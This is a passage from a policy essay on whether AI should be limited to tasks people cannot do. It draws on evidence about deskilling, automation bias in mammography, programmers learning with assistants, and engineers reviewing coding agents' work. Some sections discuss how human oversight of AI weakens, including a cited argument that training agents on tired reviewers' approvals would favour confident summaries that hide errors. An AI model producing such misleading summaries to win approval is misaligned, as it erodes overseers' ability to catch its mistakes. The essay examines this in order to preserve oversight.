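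Interval cancers give a more cautious measure of the harm, because a woman with one was in fact falsely reassured. Under ordinary reading, there would be about 1,000 cancers among 148,000 women screened. At the trial's rates, about 260 of those would be interval cancers, compared with 229 among the same number of women screened with AI. By this measure, a ban would lead to 31 more interval cancers, though the true effect could be anything from 91 more to 47 fewer.

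The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less threatening. Seventy-five were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 had grown beyond the smallest stage, compared with 48. Nobody yet knows whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. The trial did not measure deaths or how many women received unnecessary treatment. The best single estimate is still 67 missed cancers per 1,000, but it is unclear how many of those women would come to harm.

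A ban would also require radiologists to do roughly 88,000 additional readings for every 100,000 women. A programme that could not find the staff might have to give up double reading. In Danish data from before AI, one reader caught 63.7% of cancers and two readers together caught 73.9%, according to *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. One unaided reader would therefore miss about 100 more of every 1,000 cancers than two would, in addition to those missed because the AI was given up.

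Supporters of the rule could avoid these drawbacks by taking "cannot" to mean "cannot do well enough", as India did with concrete mixers. Two radiologists working without AI did not reach 80.5% in this trial, so a regulator could allow the AI, but the rule would then reserve hardly any reading for radiologists alone.

### Minimum reading volumes

Mammography already has a form of minimum practice requirement. American federal rules require radiologists who read mammograms to interpret at least 960 every two years. England's breast screening programme has long asked its readers for at least 5,000 a year, about ten times the American rate. A gap that large suggests that neither number is based on firm evidence about how much practice a reader needs.

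A 44% cut would matter much more in England. A reader who now does the minimum of 5,000 readings a year would drop to about 2,800, and only those who now do almost 9,000 or more would stay above the minimum. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI would have few second readings to remove and the Swedish saving would not apply. Even if it did, anyone who now reads more than about 1,720 mammograms in two years would still meet the American minimum.

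English managers could keep everyone above 5,000 readings a year by employing fewer readers. Suppose 100 people each do 5,000 readings a year. After a 44% cut in readings, only 56 of them could still do that many. Those 56 would stay in practice, but if the AI failed, they would have to do the original 500,000 readings, or about 9,000 each. A minimum for each reader therefore protects individual skill but doesn't ensure that a programme has enough skilled readers if the AI fails.

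Lowering the minimum would keep more readers in the programme with less practice each, but each might still see as many cancers as before. Under ordinary double reading, a reader who does 5,000 readings a year sees about 25 of the cancers that screening finds. After the cut to 2,800 readings, the same person would see between 16 and 32, depending on how many of the cancers the AI sends to two readers. The figure is probably towards the top of that range, because the AI is supposed to send the most suspicious scans to both. Most of the lost practice would be on normal scans, which help readers learn how much healthy breasts vary and so avoid false alarms.

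AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, the Swedish trial's lead author, as saying that AI could free radiologists for other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times. Some of that work would exercise the same skills, such as reading mammograms of women who have found a lump. If managers assign radiologists to unrelated scans instead, other patients will benefit, but the radiologists will not stay in practice at reading mammograms.

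A radiologist can also meet either minimum with the AI's marks on every scan, just as a reactor operator can complete the required shifts by watching. To preserve unaided performance, a programme could have radiologists record their own opinion on some scans before the AI's marks appear. This would add little work, and patients would still benefit from the AI's opinion. The programme would also have a steady record of how well each radiologist does alone.

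### Catching what the AI misses

Readers in full practice still have trouble noticing an AI's mistakes. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. The experiment was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain.

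The Swedish trial is consistent with this experiment. AI can help radiologists find more cancers in total while making them worse at finding the ones it misses, and the trial's totals already reflect any cancers lost that way. But human oversight requires radiologists to catch the cancers that the AI misses. The experiment's readers were experienced and still had their skill, since they did well on the same scans without the prompts. They did worse with the prompts because of automation bias, which more practice would do little to reduce.

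Training people to use AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, reasoned less accurately when a chatbot's advice contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

There is very little evidence on whether radiologists get worse at reading scans unaided after years of working with AI. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found just one direct study of lost skill in any field of medicine, the Polish one. That search missed the Japanese and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, so similar work on mammography may exist. The Swedish trial could have tested its radiologists without AI at the beginning and the end, but none of its published analyses reports such a test.

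Some doctors doubt that old skills are always worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, recalls once worrying that young surgeons who learned keyhole surgery did not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they seldom need to, because they can handle most complications with the newer methods.

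The comparison is less reassuring for screening. A surgeon usually sees a complication during the operation, whereas a radiologist who overlooks a cancer may not find out for two years, if ever. An AI that gradually got worse, perhaps after a hospital bought new X-ray equipment, could miss many cancers before anyone noticed. Sánchez recounts a similar problem with a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before outside researchers tested it and found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge its overall accuracy.

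A skilled reader could not have discovered that kind of failure by looking harder at individual scans. Screening programmes can discover it by checking their records for a rise in interval cancers, and can do so sooner by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without AI. This sampling requires radiologists who still read well unaided, but far fewer than a ban would. If two radiologists each read 5% of scans without AI, the extra work would be about 10,000 readings per 100,000 women, compared with 88,000 under a ban.

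## Software engineers who check AI-written code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and engineers there spend much of their time directing it and checking its work. Unlike the Polish endoscopists, who had decades of practice before they first used AI, many new programmers will start using it without that experience, because the small tasks beginners used to learn on are also the easiest to automate. The experiments most relevant to software therefore concern never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place.

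### Learning a new library with AI

Programmers regularly have to learn new libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used the Python language at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, got a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept counting while other code ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Then they took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the library's main ideas.

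The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. Either way, chance would rarely produce a gap this large. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

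The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. This result is less secure than the overall one because Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question. A plausible explanation is that programmers without AI got more practice with errors. The typical programmer in that group ran into three during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and programmers had to correct the misunderstanding to continue. An assistant that prevents such errors also takes away practice in diagnosing them, and an engineer who checks AI-written code needs that skill more than most others.

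Nobody in the trial knew Trio beforehand, so the trial measured how well people gained a new skill rather than whether they lost an existing one. Tom Smykowski, quoted in InfoQ (2026), objected that the trial shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right, but experienced engineers also have to learn new things, and the people without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The short timescale is a bigger limitation. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and people who used Trio in their jobs for months might catch up. On the other hand, the assistant only answered questions in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss of learning with agents, which do the whole job and need less from the user.

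### Which ways of using the assistant preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of participants' screens and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
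| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |

People who used the assistant to understand the code scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference, so the benefit probably came from thinking about the code. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the result might partly reflect curious programmers who ask better questions and would also do better on any quiz.

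An ability test would have banned all six approaches, because most of the programmers could do the tasks without AI. It would even have banned the explanations, since a colleague can explain a library. An effect test could allow the first three approaches and ban the others, but an employer would need to know what each engineer had asked the assistant.

### A chatbot and a guided tutor at school

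In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned differently designed tools at random to avoid the problem of people choosing their own approach. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised maths problems in class, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some with a guided tutor built on the same AI model, and the rest with only their notes and textbook. They all then took an exam on similar problems without any help.

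Compared with students who had no AI, those who used the chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Those who used the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice, with no detectable difference on the exam. These percentages are relative. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students without AI averaged about 32 out of 100 on the exam, so a 17% drop is about five points.

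Teachers had given the guided tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and it was instructed to offer hints without giving away the answer. Students with the plain chatbot most often typed "What is the answer?", and its reply was correct only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless concluded that these students learned less mainly because they relied on the chatbot instead of working through the material, not because of its mistakes. Those students did not notice that they had learned less, and students with the guided tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results.

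Both groups practised the same problems, so whether students could do them unaided had no bearing on which tool caused harm. A rule restricting AI to tasks beyond human ability would therefore treat the chatbot and the tutor alike. A rule about design could require a learning tool to withhold the answer, but the two tools also differed in other ways, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from withholding it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a later experiment in which every student had an AI tutor and an algorithm adjusted the difficulty of the problems for some of them. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) compare current AI systems unfavourably with a good mentor, who cares more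 about a learner's progress than about immediate results.

An ordinary chatbot does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and wrote an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. Students who used it to explain ideas kept their gains, while those who had it draft their essays wrote somewhat better ones at the time but no better once they had to write without it. The test mostly measured recall and understanding of the reading, which may depend less on practice than solving a maths problem or finding a bug does.

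### Accountants who lost their software

Older evidence from accounting covers a much longer period. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish company that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment whose cost a business spreads over several years. This work is complicated because Finnish accounts and tax returns can treat that cost differently. In 2015 the company decided to replace the software with a general accounting system that left much of the work to people.

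By then, one accountant had forgotten how to do the work by hand. Another had started after the software arrived and had never learned. They couldn't tell managers which features the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one had been doing. The company left out one function, thinking it was a luxury. The accountants found out what it was for when the balance sheet stopped matching, after nobody had made a necessary adjustment for two years.

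Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often. The company had used the software for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to a follow-up, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). The accountants recovered the skill by studying the regulations, copying the old software's forms into spreadsheets, taking courses and paying the software's supplier for advice. They could get that advice only because someone outside the company still understood the work.

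The old software also came with a guide to its logic, but the accountants rarely opened it because the program worked so well. Giving people an explanation may therefore not be enough if they can get the result without reading it, whereas the guided maths tutor left students little choice but to think.

### Engineers who oversee agents

A coding agent can plan a change to a program, edit the files and run tests before an engineer looks at anything. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers about using such agents, held in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers set limits for the agent, planned the job with it and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched it work.

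The developers found the code hard to review because they had not written it. One who wanted to change a font size spent quite a while working out how the program was put together. When an agent fixed a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else. These developers had not necessarily lost any skill. They resembled Bainbridge's operator who has to take over a plant without having followed what it was doing.

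To save time, many engineers judged the agent's plan instead of its code, or assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also skimmed for anything odd and tended to trust the agent on technology they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This is worrying because the trial with Trio suggests that a reviewer who learned a language by having an agent write it may be poor at spotting the agent's errors.

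Others were stricter. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues made decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and 99 survey responses, also found that experienced developers supervised agents closely and kept them away from complex work. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so those habits may not have lasted. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who put most of their effort into the plan so they would have less to supervise later. They sometimes compared feedback from several agents to find the plan's weak points. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs getting through review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code.

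Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", because approving an agent's work gives people less practice at gathering evidence and weighing alternatives than doing the work themselves. They add that the problem could worsen if companies use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired reviewers approve whatever has a smooth and confident summary, the training will favour such summaries, which make mistakes harder to notice.

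This argument relies on other people's research and includes no new experiment. Much of that research concerns people who used AI to do a task or who reported on their own attention. None of the researchers tested reviewers' skills before and after months of overseeing agents, and Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't test their developers' skills either. Some of what reviewers describe may be fatigue, which rest would cure, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks as well as practice.

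They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The first point is good, but the second is less certain, since developers have already changed how they work, and planning a job carefully with an agent seems sensible.

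The remedies proposed by Mitchell and colleagues would let agents keep doing work that people can do. Reviewers would write down their own view before seeing the agent's, and regularly do the underlying task without AI. Managers could plant errors, as Gan and Gan suggest, or check whether reviewers were spending less time on each decision while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it.

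### What the rule would mean for junior engineers

People can write almost any ordinary program if they have enough time, so a strict ability test would bar AI from most coding. It might still allow an AI to look for security flaws that experts had missed. As with the radiologist's ten thousand films, companies could argue that the volume of work is beyond human ability, because no team can write as much code in a week as a thousand agents.

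Restricting AI to tasks beyond human ability would slow developers considerably. InfoQ cites research by Anthropic in which AI cut the time for some tasks by 80% when developers already had the relevant skills, so such a task would take five times as long without AI. Anthropic sells coding tools and did not get this figure from an experiment, so it may be too high. Shen and Tamkin cite field experiments at large companies in which an older kind of tool, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised output by about 27%.

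The rule would help beginners most. Junior engineers have traditionally learned how programs go wrong by fixing small bugs, writing tests and making minor changes while a senior colleague reviewed their work. Less experienced programmers also tend to gain the most speed from AI, as Shen and Tamkin note, so employers have the strongest reason to give it to the people who most need the practice. In the Trio trial, the people who had the assistant write everything finished fastest but scored 39%, and a manager who saw only their finished code would have had no reason to worry.

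Companies may also train too few people. A firm that lets its juniors work slowly by hand pays for their training, and a rival can then hire them. Each firm would therefore prefer that others do the training, which is a reason to require it of all of them. A requirement short of a ban could have juniors do a share of their bug fixes without AI and pass a supervised test of finding errors before they approve an agent's changes to important systems. Senior engineers could go on using agents for everything else. The experiments do not show what share of their bug fixes juniors should do without AI.

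Enforcing even that could be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. The researchers solved the problem by recruiting elsewhere and recording participants' screens. An employer can block AI tools on its own computers, but a regulator who sees only the finished code can't reliably tell whether AI wrote it. A supervised test is easier to enforce, and it measures the skill directly.

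### Skills that programmers were right to give up

Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which spells out a processor's instructions one by one. Compilers later took over this work by translating more readable languages into those instructions. Most programmers today cannot write assembly and don't need to. A rule in the 1950s that strictly limited automation to tasks beyond human ability would have banned compilers, since people could do the translation by hand, and held back nearly all later software.

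Rinta-Kahila and colleagues make the same point about joined-up handwriting and changing gears by hand. They see no harm in losing a skill that is truly obsolete. Losing a skill becomes a problem when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand, as the accountants did.

AI-written code is closer to the accountants' case than to assembly. A compiler follows the exact rules of a programming language, so a programmer can work out what a program will do without reading the assembly. An AI starts from a request in ordinary English, which can mean several things, so someone has to check whether the code does what the user wanted. Formal proof checking can do part of this where people can state their requirements exactly. For the rest, engineers still need to read the code and find its errors. They probably don't need to remember the finer points of a language's grammar. Shen and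 Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct such mistakes.

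## The pro-worker AI proposal and its critics

A company that lets its juniors work slowly by hand to learn may lose them to rivals once they are trained. Economists have studied this disincentive to train for decades, but those who want to redirect AI worry mostly about wages, and few of them support bans. They would change taxes, public purchasing and competition policy so that developers build more tools that make human work more valuable. Their proposals are the most developed version of the effect test, under which a machine may take on work if that raises the value of what people do.

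### Production as a set of tasks

The proposals build on a model that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from 2018. In the model, production consists of tasks, and firms assign each task to workers or machines. Automation moves a task from workers to machines. The firm then needs fewer hours of work, which is the displacement effect. Its costs also fall, so it can cut its price, sell more and hire people for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks for people to do, which increases demand for workers.

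Suppose a company surveys houses for buyers. Each survey consists of ten one-hour tasks, and the company pays workers $20 an hour and sells each survey at cost. It sells 1,000 surveys a week, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by about 1.5%. It then automates two of the ten tasks.

| | No machine | Machine costing $19 a task | Machine costing $1 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a survey | $200 | $198 | $162 |
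| Surveys sold a week | 1,000 | 1,015 | 1,372 |
| Hours of human work a week | 10,000 | 8,122 | 10,974 |
| Workers' share of the cost | 100% | 81% | 99% |

Acemoglu and his co-authors call the $19 machine "so-so" automation. It is just cheap enough for the company to buy, but it lowers the price by only 1%, so sales barely rise and 19% of the work disappears. The $1 machine takes over the same two tasks but lowers the price by 19%, and the extra surveys sold create more work than the machine removed. This gain requires sales to rise by more than 25%, because people now do eight tasks per survey instead of ten. If sales did not rise at all, either machine would cut hours by a fifth.

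New tasks can make up for some of the loss. If surveyors with the $19 machine also offered an hour of advice on heat loss, and every buyer paid for it, weekly hours would recover to about 9,140. According to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), most of the work that has offset automation since the Industrial Revolution came from new tasks. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But the new work often went to people other than those who were displaced. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial.

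The example also shows that a machine can add jobs while removing the practice that builds skill. Both machines end all practice at the same two tasks, but with the cheap one the company employs more surveyors than before. Policymakers who judged machines by their effect on employment would approve of the cheap one, even if surveyors learned to recognise a bad foundation by doing those tasks.

### The Turing Trap

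In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that researchers have since put too much effort into building machines that imitate people. A machine that imitates a worker can replace her, so she loses bargaining power. Wealth and then political power move to whoever owns the machines, and the people who lost out are trapped because they have no means of improving their position. A government could share out the gains, but the recipients would depend on the goodwill of those in control.

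Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating human work is a poor way to create wealth. He imagines engineers 3,500 years ago automating every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that nobody had before.

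He therefore wants developers to work on problems that are hard for people and easy for machines. This research goal is close to the ability test, but he does not want it made law. He writes that "the solution is not to slow down technology", and he prefers broad tax and training incentives to bans on particular technologies. His reason is that it is often hard to tell in practice which technologies replace workers and which help them.

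He argues that several incentives favour imitation. A researcher who copies a human ability knows that the task is possible and useful. A manager can swap a machine into one task without reorganising the business. American tax law also favours machines over staff. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. A company that made a billion dollars in profit with no employees would generate far less tax than one that made the same profit with a thousand employees.

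*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) disputes this diagnosis. It calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and largely untested, and doubts Brynjolfsson's main example of augmentation, Amazon's reinvention of the bookshop. It also blames the concentration of wealth on the economic system rather than Turing's test, and objects that talk of a trap hides the possibility of democratic control over technology. Brynjolfsson would presumably answer that voters have less influence once nobody needs their labour. That is a guess about politics, but the vagueness of the distinction is a practical problem for anyone who wants to write it into law.

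### What counts as pro-worker

The MIT economists Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson tried to make the distinction more precise in their 2026 proposal. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". They sort technologies into five kinds and count only one as pro-worker without qualification.

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
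|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | Could go either way | Unclear |
| Makes existing machines better | Faster cable stripper | Could go either way | Unclear |
| Automates tasks | Robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Device that reads blood oxygen without a lab test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |
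| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate the categories. The first directs an untrained person with a screwdriver through every repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise. The second suggests tests to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and provides practice cases, much as a flight simulator does. The third helps aircraft mechanics learn to repair spacecraft, which almost nobody does yet. Acemoglu and colleagues count only the third as clearly pro-worker, because the second would also help novices compete with trained mechanics.

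Real tools are harder to classify. Engineers at Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, use an AI assistant that drafts maintenance reports and suggests repairs. It has reportedly halved the average time they spend on a report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for engineers, but they have no wage data. They also describe an assistant that guides cleaners through their jobs and checks the results, and compare it with the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from it. An inspector would have trouble telling from the software which one was pro-worker.

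### Why the proposal steers

The nine measures in the proposal mostly change incentives. Governments would tax hiring and training about as heavily as equipment and software. Competition authorities would examine mergers more strictly, since start-ups tend to build whatever the dominant AI firms will buy. Workers would have more say in how employers use AI, partly through safety rules on untested systems and intrusive monitoring. Legal protection for expertise would stop companies from freely training an AI on the work of the employees it will replace.

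Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to use their purchasing power, along with research grants and prizes, to get better tools for nurses and teachers. American government insurance programmes pay 43% of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill, and public funds cover 92% of spending on schools. In one precedent, a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties, and the share of American hospitals with electronic records then rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. Under the proposal, governments would also hire more AI experts and relax occupational licensing.

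A strict rule limiting AI to tasks beyond human ability would ban several tools the proposal is meant to encourage. Schneider's engineers used to write their reports by hand, so the rule would ban their AI assistant. Yet it would allow a machine that does something no person can do but creates no work for anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues also value automation for making things cheap and widely available, such as blood sugar tests for diabetics, which once took considerable expertise. They want a better balance between automation and collaboration, and a tax or a grant can shift that balance by degrees.

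The case for pro-worker AI rests partly on a forecast that AI will more often work as a partner than as a replacement. Its proponents argue that an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes. This forecast already looked doubtful in software in 2026. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that about three quarters of new code at Google came from AI that year, up from about half in late 2025. Engineers still approved the code, but they wrote much less of it. As AI gets better at expert work, a policy has to pay firms more to keep experts involved.

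The proposal also does not guarantee oversight, because its test is what expertise is worth, not what people can do unaided. A mechanic might earn more with the assistant and gradually forget how to find a fault without it. The licensing measure could make this worse. A nurse practitioner who can safely do some of a doctor's work only with AI is poorly equipped to notice when the AI is wrong. The risk is small for the many nurse practitioners who can already do much of that work unaided. A licensing board could distinguish the two groups by testing applicants without AI.

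### Scarce skills and shared skills

Acemoglu and colleagues compare two jobs to show that expertise pays well only when it is scarce. School crossing guards in the United States typically earn around $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Both jobs prevent collisions, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

Gans, an economist, uses this point against the proposal in *wtf is pro worker ai*. If a tool expands what workers can do, more people have the skill, so it becomes less scarce and its price tends to fall. To count as pro-worker, a technology would therefore have to spread expertise and also keep it valuable. Gans compares the tool to a school. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, and lost that advantage once everyone learned. By the proposal's logic, universal education would have mixed effects on workers,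 yet nobody calls it anti-worker.

He also thinks a case for steering AI should begin with something the market fails to price, just as economists decided that fossil fuels were a problem because their price left out the cost of pollution. In his view, the nine measures are mostly things Acemoglu and colleagues would have liked anyway. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that planners cannot foresee which jobs a technology will create. For example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

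The proposal partly answers the first objection. It classes tools that spread expertise as unclear rather than harmful, and it would relax licensing so that newcomers can compete with established experts. New tasks, such as repairing spacecraft, also avoid the contradiction at first because nobody yet earns a premium for doing them. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that this lasts only until the first trainees become the established experts. Gans is right that a law cannot rely heavily on the definition.

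A better answer to his demand for an unpriced cost is that owners can gain from automation even when it lowers total output. Workers at a very profitable firm often earn more than they could elsewhere because the firm depends on what they know. Managers can increase the owners' share by making those workers replaceable. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research which found that firms target such well-paid tasks for automation. Automating for this reason would be a market failure, though it is unclear how much AI investment it explains.

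To preserve oversight, a policy should protect people's ability to work unaided rather than the price of their skills. If ten times as many people could read an X-ray unaided, radiologists would earn less, but hospitals would be much better at catching an AI's mistakes. Schools spread this kind of ability. A tool that tells an untrained person which screw to turn also lets more people do the job, but they can't do it once the tool is switched off.

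### Automation that helps less skilled workers

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) replied directly to Brynjolfsson in *The Turing Transformation*. They argue that the effect on workers depends on whose tasks a machine takes over. If it automates a rare and expensive skill, people without that skill can do the rest of the job, so more of them can compete for the work and their incomes may rise. Augmentation can have the opposite effect by making a few top workers even more productive. The same technology can therefore automate one worker's tasks and augment another's, according to a Rotman School of Management article on the same argument.

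Some evidence supports them. Singh and colleagues summarise a study of customer support in which AI raised productivity mostly among less experienced staff, while the work of the most skilled got slightly worse. Ride-hailing apps had a similar effect on taxi driving by removing the need to know a city's streets. Many more Americans became drivers, and Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that drivers' average earnings fell from 67% of the national average in 2000 to 55% in 2018.

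Acemoglu and colleagues accept that ride-hailing apps benefited new drivers, who evidently preferred driving to their alternatives. They still don't call the apps pro-worker, because established drivers lost income and driverless taxis may now replace the new drivers too. Whether the apps count as pro-worker depends on how much weight one gives each group, and economics does not settle that.

Automation that opens a job to beginners threatens safety mainly where errors are serious and hard to notice. A driver who has always followed a navigation app never learned the streets, which is a mild form of never-skilling. This does little harm, because passengers notice a wrong turn and lose only a few minutes. The danger is much greater with an aircraft mechanic who has only ever followed instructions, because neither she nor the passengers would notice a bad instruction.

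### Automating one part of a job

Most jobs combine many tasks, so a machine that takes over one of them gives the worker more time for the others. A 2026 Gulf Today editorial concludes that automation and augmentation often go together and that "You can't block one and not the other." It therefore opposes taxes on AI and instead recommends retraining, unemployment insurance and easier licensing.

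An American patent examiner might once have spent a full day searching thousands of documents to see whether an invention was new. An AI search tool now suggests similar documents in seconds, and almost 80% of examiners had used such tools by June 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call this pro-worker, provided that examiners use the time saved for deeper comparisons and don't just process more applications. A ban on automating the search would also have prevented those deeper comparisons.

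The objection defeats any rule that tries to sort whole technologies into two categories. It is weaker against a rule about particular tasks, because some tasks matter more to a job than others. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them typing, but went on strike in 2023 partly because AI might write the story. Giving workers more time also doesn't guarantee that they keep their skills. The operators Bainbridge described found the hard parts of their job harder once the easy parts were automated. An examiner who no longer reads widely might slowly lose the background knowledge she needs to make good comparisons, though nobody seems to have tested this.

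Designers can sometimes provide the benefit of a machine without taking away the user's practice. Autor and James Manyika describe one example in The Atlantic, the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows an aircraft's speed, direction and pitch in the pilot's line of sight. The pilot keeps flying by hand, which keeps her in practice and avoids a sudden handover if the screen fails. Autor and Manyika report that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with these displays than with automatic landing, though crews may use the two in different conditions. A strict rule against automating tasks that humans can do would probably ban the display as well, since pilots can combine the same readings in their heads.

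### Would firms keep the skill anyway?

An employer that relies on an imperfect AI has its own reason to keep its staff capable, because somebody has to do the work when the AI fails. Singh and colleagues modeled mathematically how much output such an employer would give up to do this. In their model, the firm chooses how much work to route through an employee who is less productive than the AI. Her involvement lowers output today but maintains the skill she will need if the AI fails.

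Let *s* be her skill, α the AI's performance when it works, π the chance that it fails, and *h* the share of the work that goes through her. Her skill in the next period is

s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where γ is how fast people lose skill when the AI does the work, and φ is how fast they learn when they are involved. The failure rate appears next to φ because the model assumes that people learn partly by taking over when the AI fails. Her skill stays level when h = γ/(φπ + γ).

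In one illustration, Singh and colleagues set φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3. With these values, a worker has to be involved in 57% of the work to keep her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails only 5% of the time. A more reliable AI thus means she has to do more to keep her skill, even though the skill is less useful because the firm seldom needs it.

The firm involves the employee less when it expects the AI to fail less often. Suppose the AI performs at 0.5 and currently fails 45% of the time, and the employee's skill is 0.25. With the other values from the same illustration, the firm would involve her in about 61% of the work if it expected a failure rate of 35% in the next period, and in none of it if it expected 30%. No real firm would rely on an AI that failed so often, so only the direction of the effect matters here. A more capable AI that failed just as often would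 not change the firm's choice, because her skill affects later output only when the AI is not working.

As in Gan and Gan's reserve calculation, cutting back on human skill is sensible if the firm alone bears the cost of failures. But Singh and colleagues' model assumes the firm knows the failure rate. A firm that believed its AI failed 1% of the time when it failed 5% of the time would keep too little skill by its own standards.

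### When employees can leave

Workers can usually take their job skills to another employer. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that firms in a competitive market would not pay for training in such general skills, because they would have to raise a trained worker's wage to match rivals' offers. Workers would have to pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned. Brynjolfsson makes a similar point about AI, and adds that many workers cannot afford their own training.

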